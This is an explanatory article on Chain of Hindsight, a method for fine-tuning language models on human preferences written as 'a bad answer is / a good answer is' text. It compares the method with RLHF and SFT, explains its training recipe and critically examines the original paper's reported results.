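# Chain of Hindsight: aligning language models with feedback written as text

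## The problem Chain of Hindsight was meant to solve

Chain of Hindsight (CoH) is a method for fine-tuning language models on human feedback. It turns the feedback into phrases in the training text. Each text has a prompt, then one answer introduced by a phrase such as "a bad answer is", then another introduced by "a good answer is". The model trains on these texts by ordinary next-token prediction and, when used, is prompted for a good answer. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, of the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the method in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, first posted in February 2023. They claimed that it is easy to optimize, can learn from negative as well as positive feedback, and significantly surpassed earlier methods on summarization and dialogue.

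### How models learned from preferences before CoH

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make real text as probable as possible, which means maximizing

$$\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

over an enormous collection of documents. The result is a model that imitates what it has read, falsehoods, insults and buggy code included. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called this objective misaligned, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

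One remedy starts from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. The simplest way to use this data is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which discards the rejected answers and continues next-token prediction on the preferred ones. SFT can also refer to training on other examples, such as the answers Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers write from scratch, but in the comparisons involving CoH it means training on the preferred answers.

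Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of both answers in a pair. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, used it to produce the InstructGPT models. They began with SFT, fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Next they trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). Their contractors, about 40 people, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. For a pair in which the labeler preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, training minimizes

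$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores then stands for the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets the reward model's score for it. An algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to run freely, this can go wrong: the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and a model under pressure to score well may drift into text that scores highly and reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore charged the model for moving away from its starting point, the SFT model. Apart from an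 optional term for pretraining text, the quantity they maximized was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model being trained assigns to the answer, π^SFT(y | x) is the probability the SFT model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the SFT model.

The procedure worked. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred the PPO models to models that had only gone through SFT. The argument for replacing RLHF in early 2023 therefore had to be that it was expensive and difficult, or that another method gave better results.

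### What the authors objected to

Liu and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes poor use of the data because it depends on hand-picked outputs that annotators liked. With preference pairs, SFT discards half of the answers. It also loses the comparison, since nothing in the remaining text shows that another answer was worse.

"Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback" objects that RLHF's reward functions are often imperfect and that the method relies on "extremely challenging optimizations". Ouyang and colleagues' own figures partly support this. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so much of the reward models' error is disagreement between people. CoH does nothing to remove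 that error, because a doubtful label in a preference dataset is just as doubtful after someone has rewritten it as "a bad answer is".

The complaint about optimization is better supported. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and used a 6-billion-parameter one instead. PPO also lowered their models' scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and they had to mix pretraining text into the updates to limit the drop. CoH also mixes in pretraining text as a precaution. A PPO run of this kind involves four networks: the model in training, the SFT model that anchors it, the reward model, and a value function that estimates how much reward to expect. CoH trains one network, with a loss that language-model developers already use.

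### Learning from failed attempts

The "hindsight" in the name comes from robotics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), including Abbeel, wanted robots to learn from a reward that indicated only whether the task succeeded. They give the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from the miss except that the shot failed. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it how to hit that spot.

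After an episode in which the robot aimed for goal g and ended up in state s, the algorithm stores the episode twice, once with g as the goal and once with s. The second copy counts as a success. This relabeling is valid because the goal affects what the robot does but not how the world responds. Andrychowicz and colleagues showed the effect on a toy problem in which a program flips one bit at a time in a string of n bits, trying to reach a target string, and receives a reward of −1 at each step until it gets there. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, solved the problem for strings of up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with it.

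The first version of the CoH paper used figure skating instead of hockey as its example, with one attempt that scores 30 and another that scores 50. Even if neither is the performance the skater wanted, each attempt, labeled with its score, is an accurate example of a performance at that level. Together, they give information about what makes a performance better. A language model's rejected answer can be used in the same way as the 30-point attempt, provided the training text labels it as rejected.

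Hindsight experience replay still hands its relabeled episodes to a reinforcement learning algorithm. To do without one, CoH needed another idea, which is to put the label in the model's input and ask for a high one later. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, had done this for games and simulated robots, again with Abbeel as a co-author. They wrote each recorded episode as a sequence of triples, one for each time step t,

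$$(\hat R_t, s_t, a_t)$$

in which s is a state, a is an action, and R̂ is the "return-to-go", the total reward that the agent went on to collect from that moment. A GPT-style network learned to predict each action from what came before it in the sequence. At use, the operator types in the return that is wanted, the network produces an action, and the program subtracts whatever reward the action earned before asking for the next. In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained such a model on nothing but random walks through a graph. Asked for the highest return, it produced shortest paths.

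The Decision Transformer paper's results on three simulated walking robots suggest that labels matter when the training data mixes clumsy and competent behavior. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, Decision Transformer and plain imitation both average 61 when trained on recordings of a single mediocre controller. When trained on recordings of an agent that was still learning, Decision Transformer averages 62 and plain imitation 23. Without labels, imitation copies the agent's clumsy behavior along with the rest, while Decision Transformer can use the labels to tell the two apart.

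Chen and colleagues also reported a result that complicates CoH's argument. Where data was plentiful, imitating only the best slice of the recordings matched or beat other methods of learning from fixed recordings, and on most tasks Decision Transformer was only competitive with it. They noted that finding the right slice required testing the results in the simulator. SFT on preferred answers filters data in the same way but doesn't need this step, because each preference pair already marks the better answer. The objection that SFT wastes data should therefore matter most when feedback is scarce, or when a model can learn something from the rejected answers that it can't learn from the preferred ones.

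### Two papers from the same month

Others were applying these ideas to language models at the same time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, proposed Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR). This was also Berkeley work, with Abbeel as a co-author (the Liu here is Fangchen Liu, not CoH's Hao Liu). HIR treats the instruction as the goal. The model receives a question with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and a script checks its answer against the known solution. If the answer is wrong, the script changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" so that it matches the answer. The model then trains on the pair. Sampling and training alternate until the model stops improving.

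Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on twelve reasoning tasks from the BigBench collection, using FLAN-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model from Google. The scores average about 68% for HIR, 56% for a baseline that trained only on the correct answers, and 35% for PPO. The gap between HIR and the baseline is the more interesting one because the two methods share nearly all of their code and differ mainly in whether they use the incorrect answers. The PPO figure is less reliable because Zhang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings on one task and used the best for all twelve. On several tasks PPO ended no better than the untrained model, which may be due more to the settings than to the algorithm.

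HIR also had sensitive settings. It adds two terms to the usual supervised loss: a contrastive term, which ties each answer to its own instruction and separates it from others, and an entropy term, which keeps the sampled answers varied. When Zhang and colleagues removed label smoothing, a common way to reduce overconfidence, the score on one logic task fell from 91.7% to 23.3%, below the model's score of 33.3% before any training.

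Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied labels much earlier, during pretraining. They split the documents into sentences or lines of code, had an automatic scorer rate each segment, and placed a "good" marker before segments above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The scorers, which stood in for human judgment, were a classifier for toxic comments, a detector of personal information, and a checker of Python style. When the trained model is used, its prompt begins with the "good" marker. The paper notes that the method resembles Decision Transformer.

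Korbak and colleagues compared this conditional training with four other ways of using the scores, including discarding bad documents and unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of unwanted text. Their models were small, with 124 million parameters, and each was trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Conditional training cut the average toxicity score to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining. It was the only method to achieve one of the best available trade-offs between good behavior and general ability on all three tasks, although discarding bad documents did better on one of them, Python style. Pretraining with labels also reduced toxicity far more than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same labels. CoH is a fine-tuning method, but these models were tiny and the target narrow, so the result is only a reason for caution about how deep CoH's effect goes.

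According to Liu and colleagues, CoH differs from the methods in both papers because the model conditions on a sequence of outputs, each paired with feedback. HIR shows the model one instruction and one answer at a time. In Korbak and colleagues' data, good and bad segments may well be adjacent, but they are successive pieces of one document, whereas the answers in a CoH text are alternative attempts at the same prompt. Liu and colleagues argue that seeing such a sequence teaches the model "to identify and correct negative attributes or errors", which it has little chance to practice with a single labeled text.

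Chain of Hindsight (CoH) also emphasizes the form of the label. Korbak and colleagues' two markers are new symbols, which have no meaning to a model before training. CoH uses ordinary sentences to draw on what a pretrained model already understands about words like "good" and "bad". HIR's instructions are in plain English too, so this difference only separates CoH from Korbak and colleagues' method. CoH also differs from HIR in the source of its feedback. CoH's experiments used existing collections of human preferences, while HIR relied on a script that had access to the right answers.

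### Publication history

Liu and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 6 February 2023 under the title "Languages are Rewards", and called the method Chain of Hindsight Finetuning, or CoHF. In that version, they compared the method with the pretrained model GPT-J and several forms of SFT, but not with RLHF. By 20 February they had added an RLHF baseline and changed the title. They posted the last preprint version in October 2023 and presented the work on 7 May 2024 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences.

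## How to build the training text and train on it

Liu and colleagues illustrate their procedure with the question "How to explain neural networks to a child?" A language model writes two answers, one beginning "Neural networks are used in" and the other beginning "A neural network is like a robot brain". A person compares them and prefers the second. Most of the decisions in reproducing CoH concern how to turn that preference into training text.

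Some of those decisions changed between the first version of the paper, the published version and the released code. The early versions also contain an ablation study, in which Liu and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time and measured the effect on two scores. The first, ROUGE, measures how much a model's summary overlaps in wording with a human-written one. The second, for dialogue, is how often the model identified the conversation that people had preferred, where guessing would be right half the time. The full recipe scored 26.90 on ROUGE and 78.8% on dialogue.

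### Putting the preference into words

The program first picks a feedback template, a fixed wording with gaps for the two answers. With one of the simplest templates, the example becomes:

> How to explain neural networks to a child? A bad answer is: Neural networks are used in … A good answer is: A neural network is like a robot brain …

The published paper has 24 feedback templates. Twelve suit any task, eight are for summaries ("give me a good summary") and four are for dialogues ("you are a helpful assistant"). The program draws one at random each time. Liu and colleagues varied the wording to give the model more diverse and meaningful labels. They generated all their feedback from ratings, though the format would also allow free-form comments from people.

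In the ablation study, using one template instead of 20 lowered ROUGE to 24.78 and dialogue accuracy to 60.6%. The large drop in dialogue accuracy is hard to reconcile with a later change to the code, in March 2023, when Liu and colleagues simplified the templates and reported similar performance. Perhaps a few templates are enough, or perhaps the single template in the ablation worked poorly for dialogue.

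Three of the 24 printed templates attach the unfavorable label to the preferred answer. One reads "bad: {positive} good: {negative}", and the other two do the same with "an unhelpful assistant" and "a disrespectful and biased assistant". Each comes directly after a correct template with the same labels in the opposite order, so someone probably reversed the labels and forgot to reverse the answers. If the training used these templates and drew them evenly, 3 of the 16 that apply to dialogue would mislabel both answers. In the four dialogue-only templates, the preferred answer would come first whatever the label, and the model could learn nothing about quality from the word "helpful". Anyone reproducing the method should correct all three. If they use the released code, it is also worth reading some of the output of the data script, `pack_hf.py`, before training on it.

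In an ablation study, Liu and colleagues swapped the good and bad labels, and ROUGE fell to 11.27 and dialogue accuracy to 18.87%. A model that ignored the labels would have scored about 50% on dialogue. This model chose the rejected conversation about four times out of five, so it had learned to tell the two apart but applied the distinction backwards. The low ROUGE score is harder to explain, because a rejected summary still summarizes the same post and was only the worse of two.

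### One answer or two

The data script in the released code can write four kinds of text from a preference pair. Liu and colleagues name them with the letters p, for positive, and n, for negative. With the template above, they look like this:

| Setting | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| `p` | A good answer is: A neural network is like a robot brain … |
| `n` | A bad answer is: Neural networks are used in … |
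| `pn` | A good answer is: A neural network is like a robot brain … A bad answer is: Neural networks are used in … |
| `np` | A bad answer is: Neural networks are used in … A good answer is: A neural network is like a robot brain … |

The script writes all four by default. A further setting, `aux`, adds more varied feedback and makes the dataset larger.

Only `pn` and `np` are chains. An `np` text shows the model a weak answer before a better one, which might teach it to correct errors. The single-answer texts are also useful because they resemble how people will use the model. A user's question comes with a good label and no earlier attempt, as in a `p` text. In the ablation study, always using the longest chain lowered ROUGE to 23.35 and dialogue accuracy to 74.7%, probably because the model had too little practice at answering without another answer in the text.

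These settings also make it easy to test the method's central claim. With `p` alone, the model trains on preferred answers and their labels, which is close to SFT. With `p,n`, it trains on single answers of both kinds, which is conditional SFT. Training one model with `p,n` and another with all four settings, for the same number of steps, shows what the chains contribute.

### Which words the model learns to predict

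The model reads the whole hindsight sequence but trains on only part of it. If the sequence consists of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where m is 1 for a token that the model should learn to predict and 0 for any other. The feedback phrases get 0. Liu and colleagues found that training on them "hinders model generation at inference time". One can see why it might: a model that had learned to write "a bad answer is" after a good answer could do the same in front of a user.

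The formula in the published paper instead puts m inside a product of probabilities, where a single feedback token would make the whole product zero. Liu and colleagues evidently meant the sum above.

The paper is less clear about which answers count toward the loss. In the first version, the model trained only on the best answer in the chain. The published formula sets m to 1 for every token outside the feedback, which covers both answers and, read literally, the question. But the sentence introducing the formula restricts the loss to model-generated text, which would exclude the question. A few paragraphs later, Liu and colleagues write that they average the loss over the last answer in the sequence.

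These rules would train different models. Suppose the text is of the `pn` type, with the better answer, the robot brain, first. If only the best answer counts, the model is trained on the robot brain. If only the last answer counts, it is trained on the worse answer and not on the better one. If both count, it learns to write each kind of answer under its own label, with only the label to distinguish them.

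The most sensible default is to train on every answer but not on the question. This agrees with the published formula and the sentence before it, and it gives the `n` texts a purpose, which they would lack if the model trained only on good answers. The rules differ enough that a replication should state which one it used, and preferably try the last-answer rule too.

### Discouraging copying

The two answers paired in a chain are often similar, and Liu and colleagues give Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues as an example. A model that has just read one answer can therefore predict much of the next by copying, without learning what makes one better than the other.

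To make copying harder, Liu and colleagues hid randomly chosen earlier tokens while the model predicted the next one. They hid 15% of these tokens in the first version of the paper and between 0% and 5% in the published version. Because this masking already made training noisier, they turned off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network to prevent overfitting.

Without masking, ROUGE fell to 25.35 and dialogue accuracy to 75.2%, the smallest losses in the ablation study on both measures. The exact masking rate is therefore probably not the top priority, although the study only compared masking with no masking, not different rates. Even at a 5% rate, at least 95% of the earlier answer remains visible to the model on average, so masking makes the shortcut less effective but doesn't eliminate it.

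### Pretraining text and other settings

To protect the model's general abilities, Liu and colleagues mix in pretraining text, as Ouyang and colleagues did. In the published experiments, they paired a batch of 512 feedback sequences with a batch of 2,048 texts from the Pile, a large public text collection. The example command in the released code instead uses C4, a collection of filtered web pages.

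A constant λ, set to 1.5, determines the relative weight of the two kinds of text, but Liu and colleagues do not specify which kind it multiplies. If each loss is an average over its own batch, feedback has 60% of the total weight when λ multiplies the feedback loss and 40% when it multiplies the other loss.

When Liu and colleagues left out the pretraining text, ROUGE fell to 20.89 and dialogue accuracy to 60.85%. No other change except swapping the labels lowered ROUGE as much. Both scores measure the tasks the model was fine-tuned on, so the harm was not limited to unrelated skills. Perhaps the model overfits when it trains only on feedback data. A comparison between CoH and another method is fair only if both get the same mix, and Liu and colleagues did add pretraining text to all their baselines.

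The remaining settings are conventional. Liu and colleagues started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and from Meta's OPT models. They combined three preference datasets, covering summaries, dialogues and answers to questions, and sampled from each in proportion to its size. They used the Adam optimizer with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Their list of hyperparameters omits the learning rate and the number of training steps, so anyone reproducing the method has to tune both.

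The released code defaults to sequences of 1,024 tokens and batches of 256. A question and two answers must fit into that length, which could be a problem for long dialogues. The example command instead sets the sequence length to 4 tokens and the batch size to 2, values that Liu and colleagues tell users to change to suit their hardware. They later added support for Meta's LLaMA models, which they found performed better than GPT-J.

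### Asking for a good answer

Implementers also need to choose the wording of the favorable label that follows the user's question. The published paper uses "Good" in one place and "A helpful answer" in another, while the server in the released code inserts "An helpful answer:", including the grammatical error.

The paper's introduction also uses "A helpful answer" as a training label, but none of the 24 printed templates contain it. A pretrained model may well treat "helpful" and "good" as near-synonyms, but relying on this has no benefit. It is safer to use a label exactly as it appears in the training text, including the punctuation.

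### What perfect training would produce

A short calculation shows what CoH would produce if training succeeded completely, though Liu and colleagues do not work this out. It assumes that the model has unlimited data and capacity, that the labels match people's choices, and that neither the masking nor the pretraining text distorts what the model learns. It also assumes that the operator samples from the model's probabilities without changing them.

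Under these conditions, next-token prediction reproduces the distribution of what follows each context in the training data. When "a good answer is" comes directly after a question, the text that follows is always the preferred answer of a pair. A model prompted this way therefore samples from the distribution of preferred answers, which is also the target of SFT on those answers.

How good are preferred answers? If both answers in each pair are independent draws from a starting model π₀, the probability that the preferred answer is y is

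$$p_{\text{win}}(y \mid x) = 2\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\Pr(y \text{ beats another draw from } \pi_0)$$

with ties settled by a coin toss. Suppose that half of the starting model's answers are acceptable and that an acceptable answer always beats an unacceptable one. The winner is unacceptable only if both draws are, which happens a quarter of the time. Perfectly trained CoH and SFT models would both give acceptable answers 75% of the time.

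RLHF has a different target. The distribution that maximizes the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If acceptable answers get a reward of 1 and the others 0, and the penalty weight β is 0.25, RLHF multiplies the probability of each acceptable answer relative to each unacceptable one by e⁴, or about 55. This raises the share of acceptable answers to 98%. The share falls as β increases, and at a β of about 0.91 RLHF would only match the 75% of CoH and SFT.

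This calculation assumes a correct reward. With a faulty reward model, the same exponential factor favors outputs that the model scores too highly. So if CoH beats RLHF in an experiment, RLHF probably fell short of its ideal because of errors in the reward, optimization problems or too strong a penalty.

CoH could give acceptable answers more than 75% of the time if people ranked more answers to each question. The best of nine independent draws would be acceptable 99.8% of the time, although SFT on the top-ranked answers would benefit equally. An operator could also use the chain to improve on the model's first answer, by labeling it "bad" and asking for a good one. In the training data, an answer ranked above an acceptable one is always acceptable, and an answer ranked above an unacceptable one is acceptable two times out of three. An ideal model's second attempt would therefore be acceptable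 about 92% of the time. Liu and colleagues try something similar in an appendix, where they ask the model to improve on its own summary.

When the good label comes first, as in the standard procedure, CoH has no such advantage, so any gain over SFT must come from learning the same target better from a limited number of pairs. This could happen because a rejected answer next to a preferred one can show the model which differences matter to people. If CoH works this way, its lead over SFT should shrink as the number of preference pairs grows.

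## How the authors tested it against RLHF

Liu and colleagues compared CoH with RLHF and several other methods on summarizing Reddit posts and holding conversations. They trained GPT-J and OPT models on three collections of preference pairs. The first, from OpenAI's WebGPT project, has 19,578 pairs of answers to questions. The second, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), has pairs of conversations between a person and a language model. The third has pairs of machine-written summaries.

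The paper compares CoH with the untuned model and four fine-tuned baselines: SFT, conditional SFT, SFT plus unlikelihood training on the rejected answers, and RLHF with PPO.

For the main test, Liu and colleagues hired 75 raters proficient in English through a third-party platform. In every comparison, a rater saw one output from CoH and one from a baseline, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Raters made separate judgments of accuracy, coherence and coverage of the post for summaries, and of helpfulness and harmlessness for conversations.

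Having people chat with the models would have cost too much, so Liu and colleagues took preferred conversations from HH, kept the person's turns, and had each model rewrite the assistant's turns. The person's lines therefore still respond to the original assistant. If that assistant asked which city the person was visiting, the next line may be "Lisbon" even though the new assistant never asked. This problem affects both models in a comparison, so it gives neither an obvious advantage, but it makes the test a poor guide to how well a model sustains a real conversation.

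### What the raters preferred

The table gives the published ratings, averaged over the criteria for each task. The last column leaves out ties.

| CoH against | Task | CoH preferred | Tie | Baseline preferred | CoH's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Summaries | 45.3% | 24.0% | 30.8% | 60% |
| RLHF | Dialogue | 36.9% | 39.8% | 23.4% | 61% |
| Conditional SFT | Summaries | 42.3% | 28.2% | 29.6% | 59% |
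| Conditional SFT | Dialogue | 36.8% | 41.0% | 22.1% | 62% |
| SFT | Summaries | 44.0% | 27.9% | 28.2% | 61% |
| SFT | Dialogue | 39.4% | 41.5% | 19.1% | 67% |

CoH beat every baseline on every criterion. The comparison with conditional SFT is the best test of the chains, because both methods learn from good and bad answers with labels. CoH beat conditional SFT by a clear but moderate margin.

Raters preferred CoH to unlikelihood training by 61.7% to 21.4% on summaries, a wider margin than CoH's 57.5% to 19.9% over the untuned model. The margin was also wider on dialogue. Unlikelihood training probably made the model worse than no fine-tuning, so CoH's win over it is only weak evidence that CoH works well.

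Raters preferred CoH to RLHF by margins that varied with the criterion. For summaries, CoH led by 49.2% to 28.9% on coverage but only 38.7% to 31.8% on accuracy. In dialogue, it led by 40.3% to 20.9% on harmlessness and 33.4% to 25.8% on helpfulness. Length may have contributed to the lead on coverage, since a longer summary can include more of the post, but Liu and colleagues do not report how long the summaries were. They print some CoH summaries next to ones from untuned GPT-J, including a pair in which GPT-J used 16 words and CoH used 52, but they print none from the RLHF model.

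The paper reports the ratings without confidence intervals or the number of comparisons, so readers can't calculate the intervals. If every comparison were independent, about 70 would be enough to distinguish the lead over RLHF on coverage from chance at the usual 5% level, and about 570 would be enough for the lead on accuracy. Seventy-five raters could easily supply that many, but several judgments from one rater, or about one post, carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

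Liu and colleagues also report 15 raters in an earlier version of the paper and 75 in the published one. In the March 2023 version, they give 75 in the text but 15 in the table captions. Some rows of ratings are identical to the decimal in the 15-rater and 75-rater versions, while others differ, so a reader can't tell which group of raters produced which figures.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the feedback's wording mattered. They trained a version of CoH with only binary labels instead of more varied natural-language feedback, and asked raters to compare its summaries with those of the full method. The reported results differ again: the full method wins by 14.1% to 11.6% in the text, but by 15.1% to 10.6% in the table, with 74.3% ties. Either way, raters had no preference about three quarters of the time, so richer wording made little difference to the summaries. The binary version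 also beat RLHF, by 42.4% to 32.1% with 26.5% ties, although these figures add up to 101%.

### How strong was the RLHF baseline?

In theory RLHF could have done better than CoH, so something probably limited this RLHF model's performance. It matters whether the cause was a weakness of RLHF in general or of this particular run.

The ratings contain a clue. Raters never compared RLHF with SFT directly, but both faced CoH. Suppose that each method has a fixed score and that the gap between two scores sets the odds of winning, as in reward modeling. On summaries, the odds of CoH beating SFT were 44.0 to 28.2, and the odds of CoH beating RLHF were 45.3 to 30.8. The implied odds of RLHF beating SFT are then

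$$\frac{44.0/28.2}{45.3/30.8} \approx 1.06$$

or about 51% of decided comparisons. The same calculation gives 57% for dialogue. These are rough estimates with unknown error, but on summaries they suggest that reinforcement learning added almost nothing to what SFT achieved. Conditional SFT comes out level with RLHF too.

Other groups, including Ouyang and colleagues, got much larger gains from PPO. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's earlier results on the same Reddit summarization task that CoH used. They trained open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, the largest close to GPT-J in size, with four random seeds each, and had GPT-3.5 compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. PPO improved quality significantly, and the gains grew with model size. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models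 beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details, several of which are easy to get wrong. Programmers often use a single token both to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to a common length. Training code normally ignores padding, so it ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to end its summary and often keeps writing. Dropout can also cause problems, because PPO compares the probability of an answer before and after an update, and dropout randomly changes that probability even when the parameters haven't changed. With these details right, they used the same learning rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO, without searching for a better one.

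Liu and colleagues report that they tuned PPO and the reward model "to obtain the best possible results". However, their list of hyperparameters has no settings specific to PPO, and they do not give the strength of the drift penalty or the reward model's size and accuracy. Without these, no one can check whether the baseline had any of the faults that Huang and colleagues describe. Liu and colleagues could not have followed Huang and colleagues' guide, which appeared in March 2024, five months after the last preprint of the CoH paper. The length of the guide's list supports one of Liu and colleagues' arguments for CoH, that RLHF is hard to carry out well. But it weakens their evidence that CoH produces better models than RLHF, because it shows how easily a PPO baseline can fall short.

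The reward model could also have been the weak point. In *Elephant in the Room* (2024), Yan Liu, Yi and colleagues ran PPO with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters. On a cleaned version of HH's mixed test set, the least accurate picked the better answer 46% of the time and the most accurate 78%. The average reward score of the trained model's answers rose with accuracy, from −8.5 to −7.5. These scores came from a reward model, not from people, but they suggest that two competent PPO runs can get quite different results when their reward models differ.

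### Overlap with reference summaries

CoH also had the highest ROUGE scores, with RLHF second and conditional SFT close behind. The published paper presents these results as a chart, but in the March 2023 version Liu and colleagues report 27.45 for CoH, 25.45 for RLHF and 24.87 for SFT. CoH scored slightly lower in the early ablation study, at 26.90.

ROUGE is a weak test of a method for learning preferences. The reference is one Reddit user's summary of their own post, and another summary can be better without resembling it. RLHF in particular trains a model to score highly on a reward model, and that score isn't based on matching the reference's wording. The human ratings are better evidence, despite the gaps in how they were reported.

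### Picking the preferred conversation

In the automatic test for dialogue, the models had to pick the preferred conversation from pairs in HH's validation set. In the March 2023 version, CoH scored 81.2%, RLHF 68.8% and SFT 64.8%. In the ablation study, the full CoH recipe scored 78.8%.

Liu and colleagues do not explain how the models chose between the two conversations. A language model can be used to choose by comparing the probabilities it assigns to each one. RLHF also includes a network built for this task, the reward model. If the 68.8% came from the language model instead, it doesn't show how well the RLHF system as a whole had learned people's preferences.

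Even the lower figure for CoH, 78.8%, is high compared with published reward models. Yan Liu and colleagues tested several of these models on a version of HH they had cleaned. To clean it, they had GPT-4 judge each pair four times, kept the pairs on which at least three judgments agreed, and replaced the original label where GPT-4 disagreed with it. They also removed pairs with toxic preferred answers and pairs with identical or empty answers. On the mixed test set, a reward model based on GPT-J scored 66.5%, Pythia-6.9B 72.2%, Starling-7B 78.2% and Starling-34B 80.2%. CoH's score would place a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 between the two Starling models.

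The two tests differ in ways that could have helped or hurt CoH. CoH had trained on HH's own training data, which a ready-made reward model may not have done. But it was tested against the original labels, which are less reliable. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes experiments that swapped preferred and rejected answers in several datasets. Confidence fell faster in reward models trained on HH than in those trained on most of the other datasets, which suggests that HH had more errors to begin with. HH also has many more pairs of similar answers, which are harder to tell apart.

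*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH are wrong (125,334 of 321,600). If that were right, a perfect judge of quality would agree with only 61% of the labels. A model could score higher by learning the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. The estimate may also be too high. CoH's accuracy is therefore unusual enough to be worth measuring again, alongside a reward model trained on the same pairs, before anyone uses such a model as a judge.

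### Larger models and second attempts

Liu and colleagues repeated the summarization test with models of different sizes. CoH did slightly worse than SFT in small models, but it overtook both SFT and RLHF as model size increased, and kept improving. This fits the idea that CoH relies on what a model learned in pretraining about the words in the labels, since small models learn less. Someone who tries CoH on a small model to save money could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

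In another test, Liu and colleagues asked each model for a summary, then for "a good and accurate summary", and then for a better and more accurate one, keeping its earlier attempts in its context. CoH's ROUGE scores rose with each request, while RLHF's did not. They conclude that the RLHF model "cannot comprehend human intentions".

That conclusion goes too far. CoH had trained on texts in which a better answer follows a worse one, so the second and third requests closely resembled its training data. RLHF as usually practiced rewards a single answer to a prompt, which doesn't teach a model to revise. The result shows that CoH learned something from the order of answers in a chain, which is useful for applications that need revisions. A fairer comparison would first give the RLHF model some training in revising, and have people judge the results.

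### Koala and shared ChatGPT conversations

The preference datasets contain answers from models much weaker than ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues therefore asked whether CoH could make up for this by using the data better. They compared it with Koala, a dialogue model that Hao Liu and Abbeel had helped build. Koala is Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to the website ShareGPT. The test questions came from held-out ShareGPT conversations, so they resembled Koala's training data more than CoH's.

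Human raters found CoH about as good as Koala, while SFT and conditional SFT on the same preference data were considerably worse. A model trained with CoH on both kinds of data did slightly better than Koala, but it also had more data, so its small lead may come from the extra data rather than the method.

CoH's result on the preference data alone is more impressive. SFT and CoH used the same base model and training settings, but only CoH matched a model trained on ChatGPT's answers. If the gap is as large as Liu and colleagues describe, this may be the paper's best evidence that CoH improves a model more than SFT does with the same preference data. They left RLHF out of this comparison, so it offers no evidence about how CoH and RLHF compare.

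### General ability

To check whether fine-tuning had made the models worse at other things, Liu and colleagues used 22 standard tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. They tested the models with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one, and with several (few-shot). The average scores were:

| | Untuned GPT-J | SFT | CoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.60 | 40.54 | 40.95 |
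| One-shot | 42.53 | 42.53 | 43.14 |
| Few-shot | 39.38 | 39.59 | 39.98 |

Liu and colleagues write that SFT lowered average performance while CoH brought moderate improvements. But SFT's average fell only in the zero-shot test, by 0.06 points, and it rose when the prompt included several examples. About four fifths of CoH's zero-shot gain of 0.35 points comes from one task, WSC, which asks whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun. CoH raised the score there from 36.5% to 42.8%. WSC is a yes-or-no test, so even the higher score is below the 50% expected from guessing.

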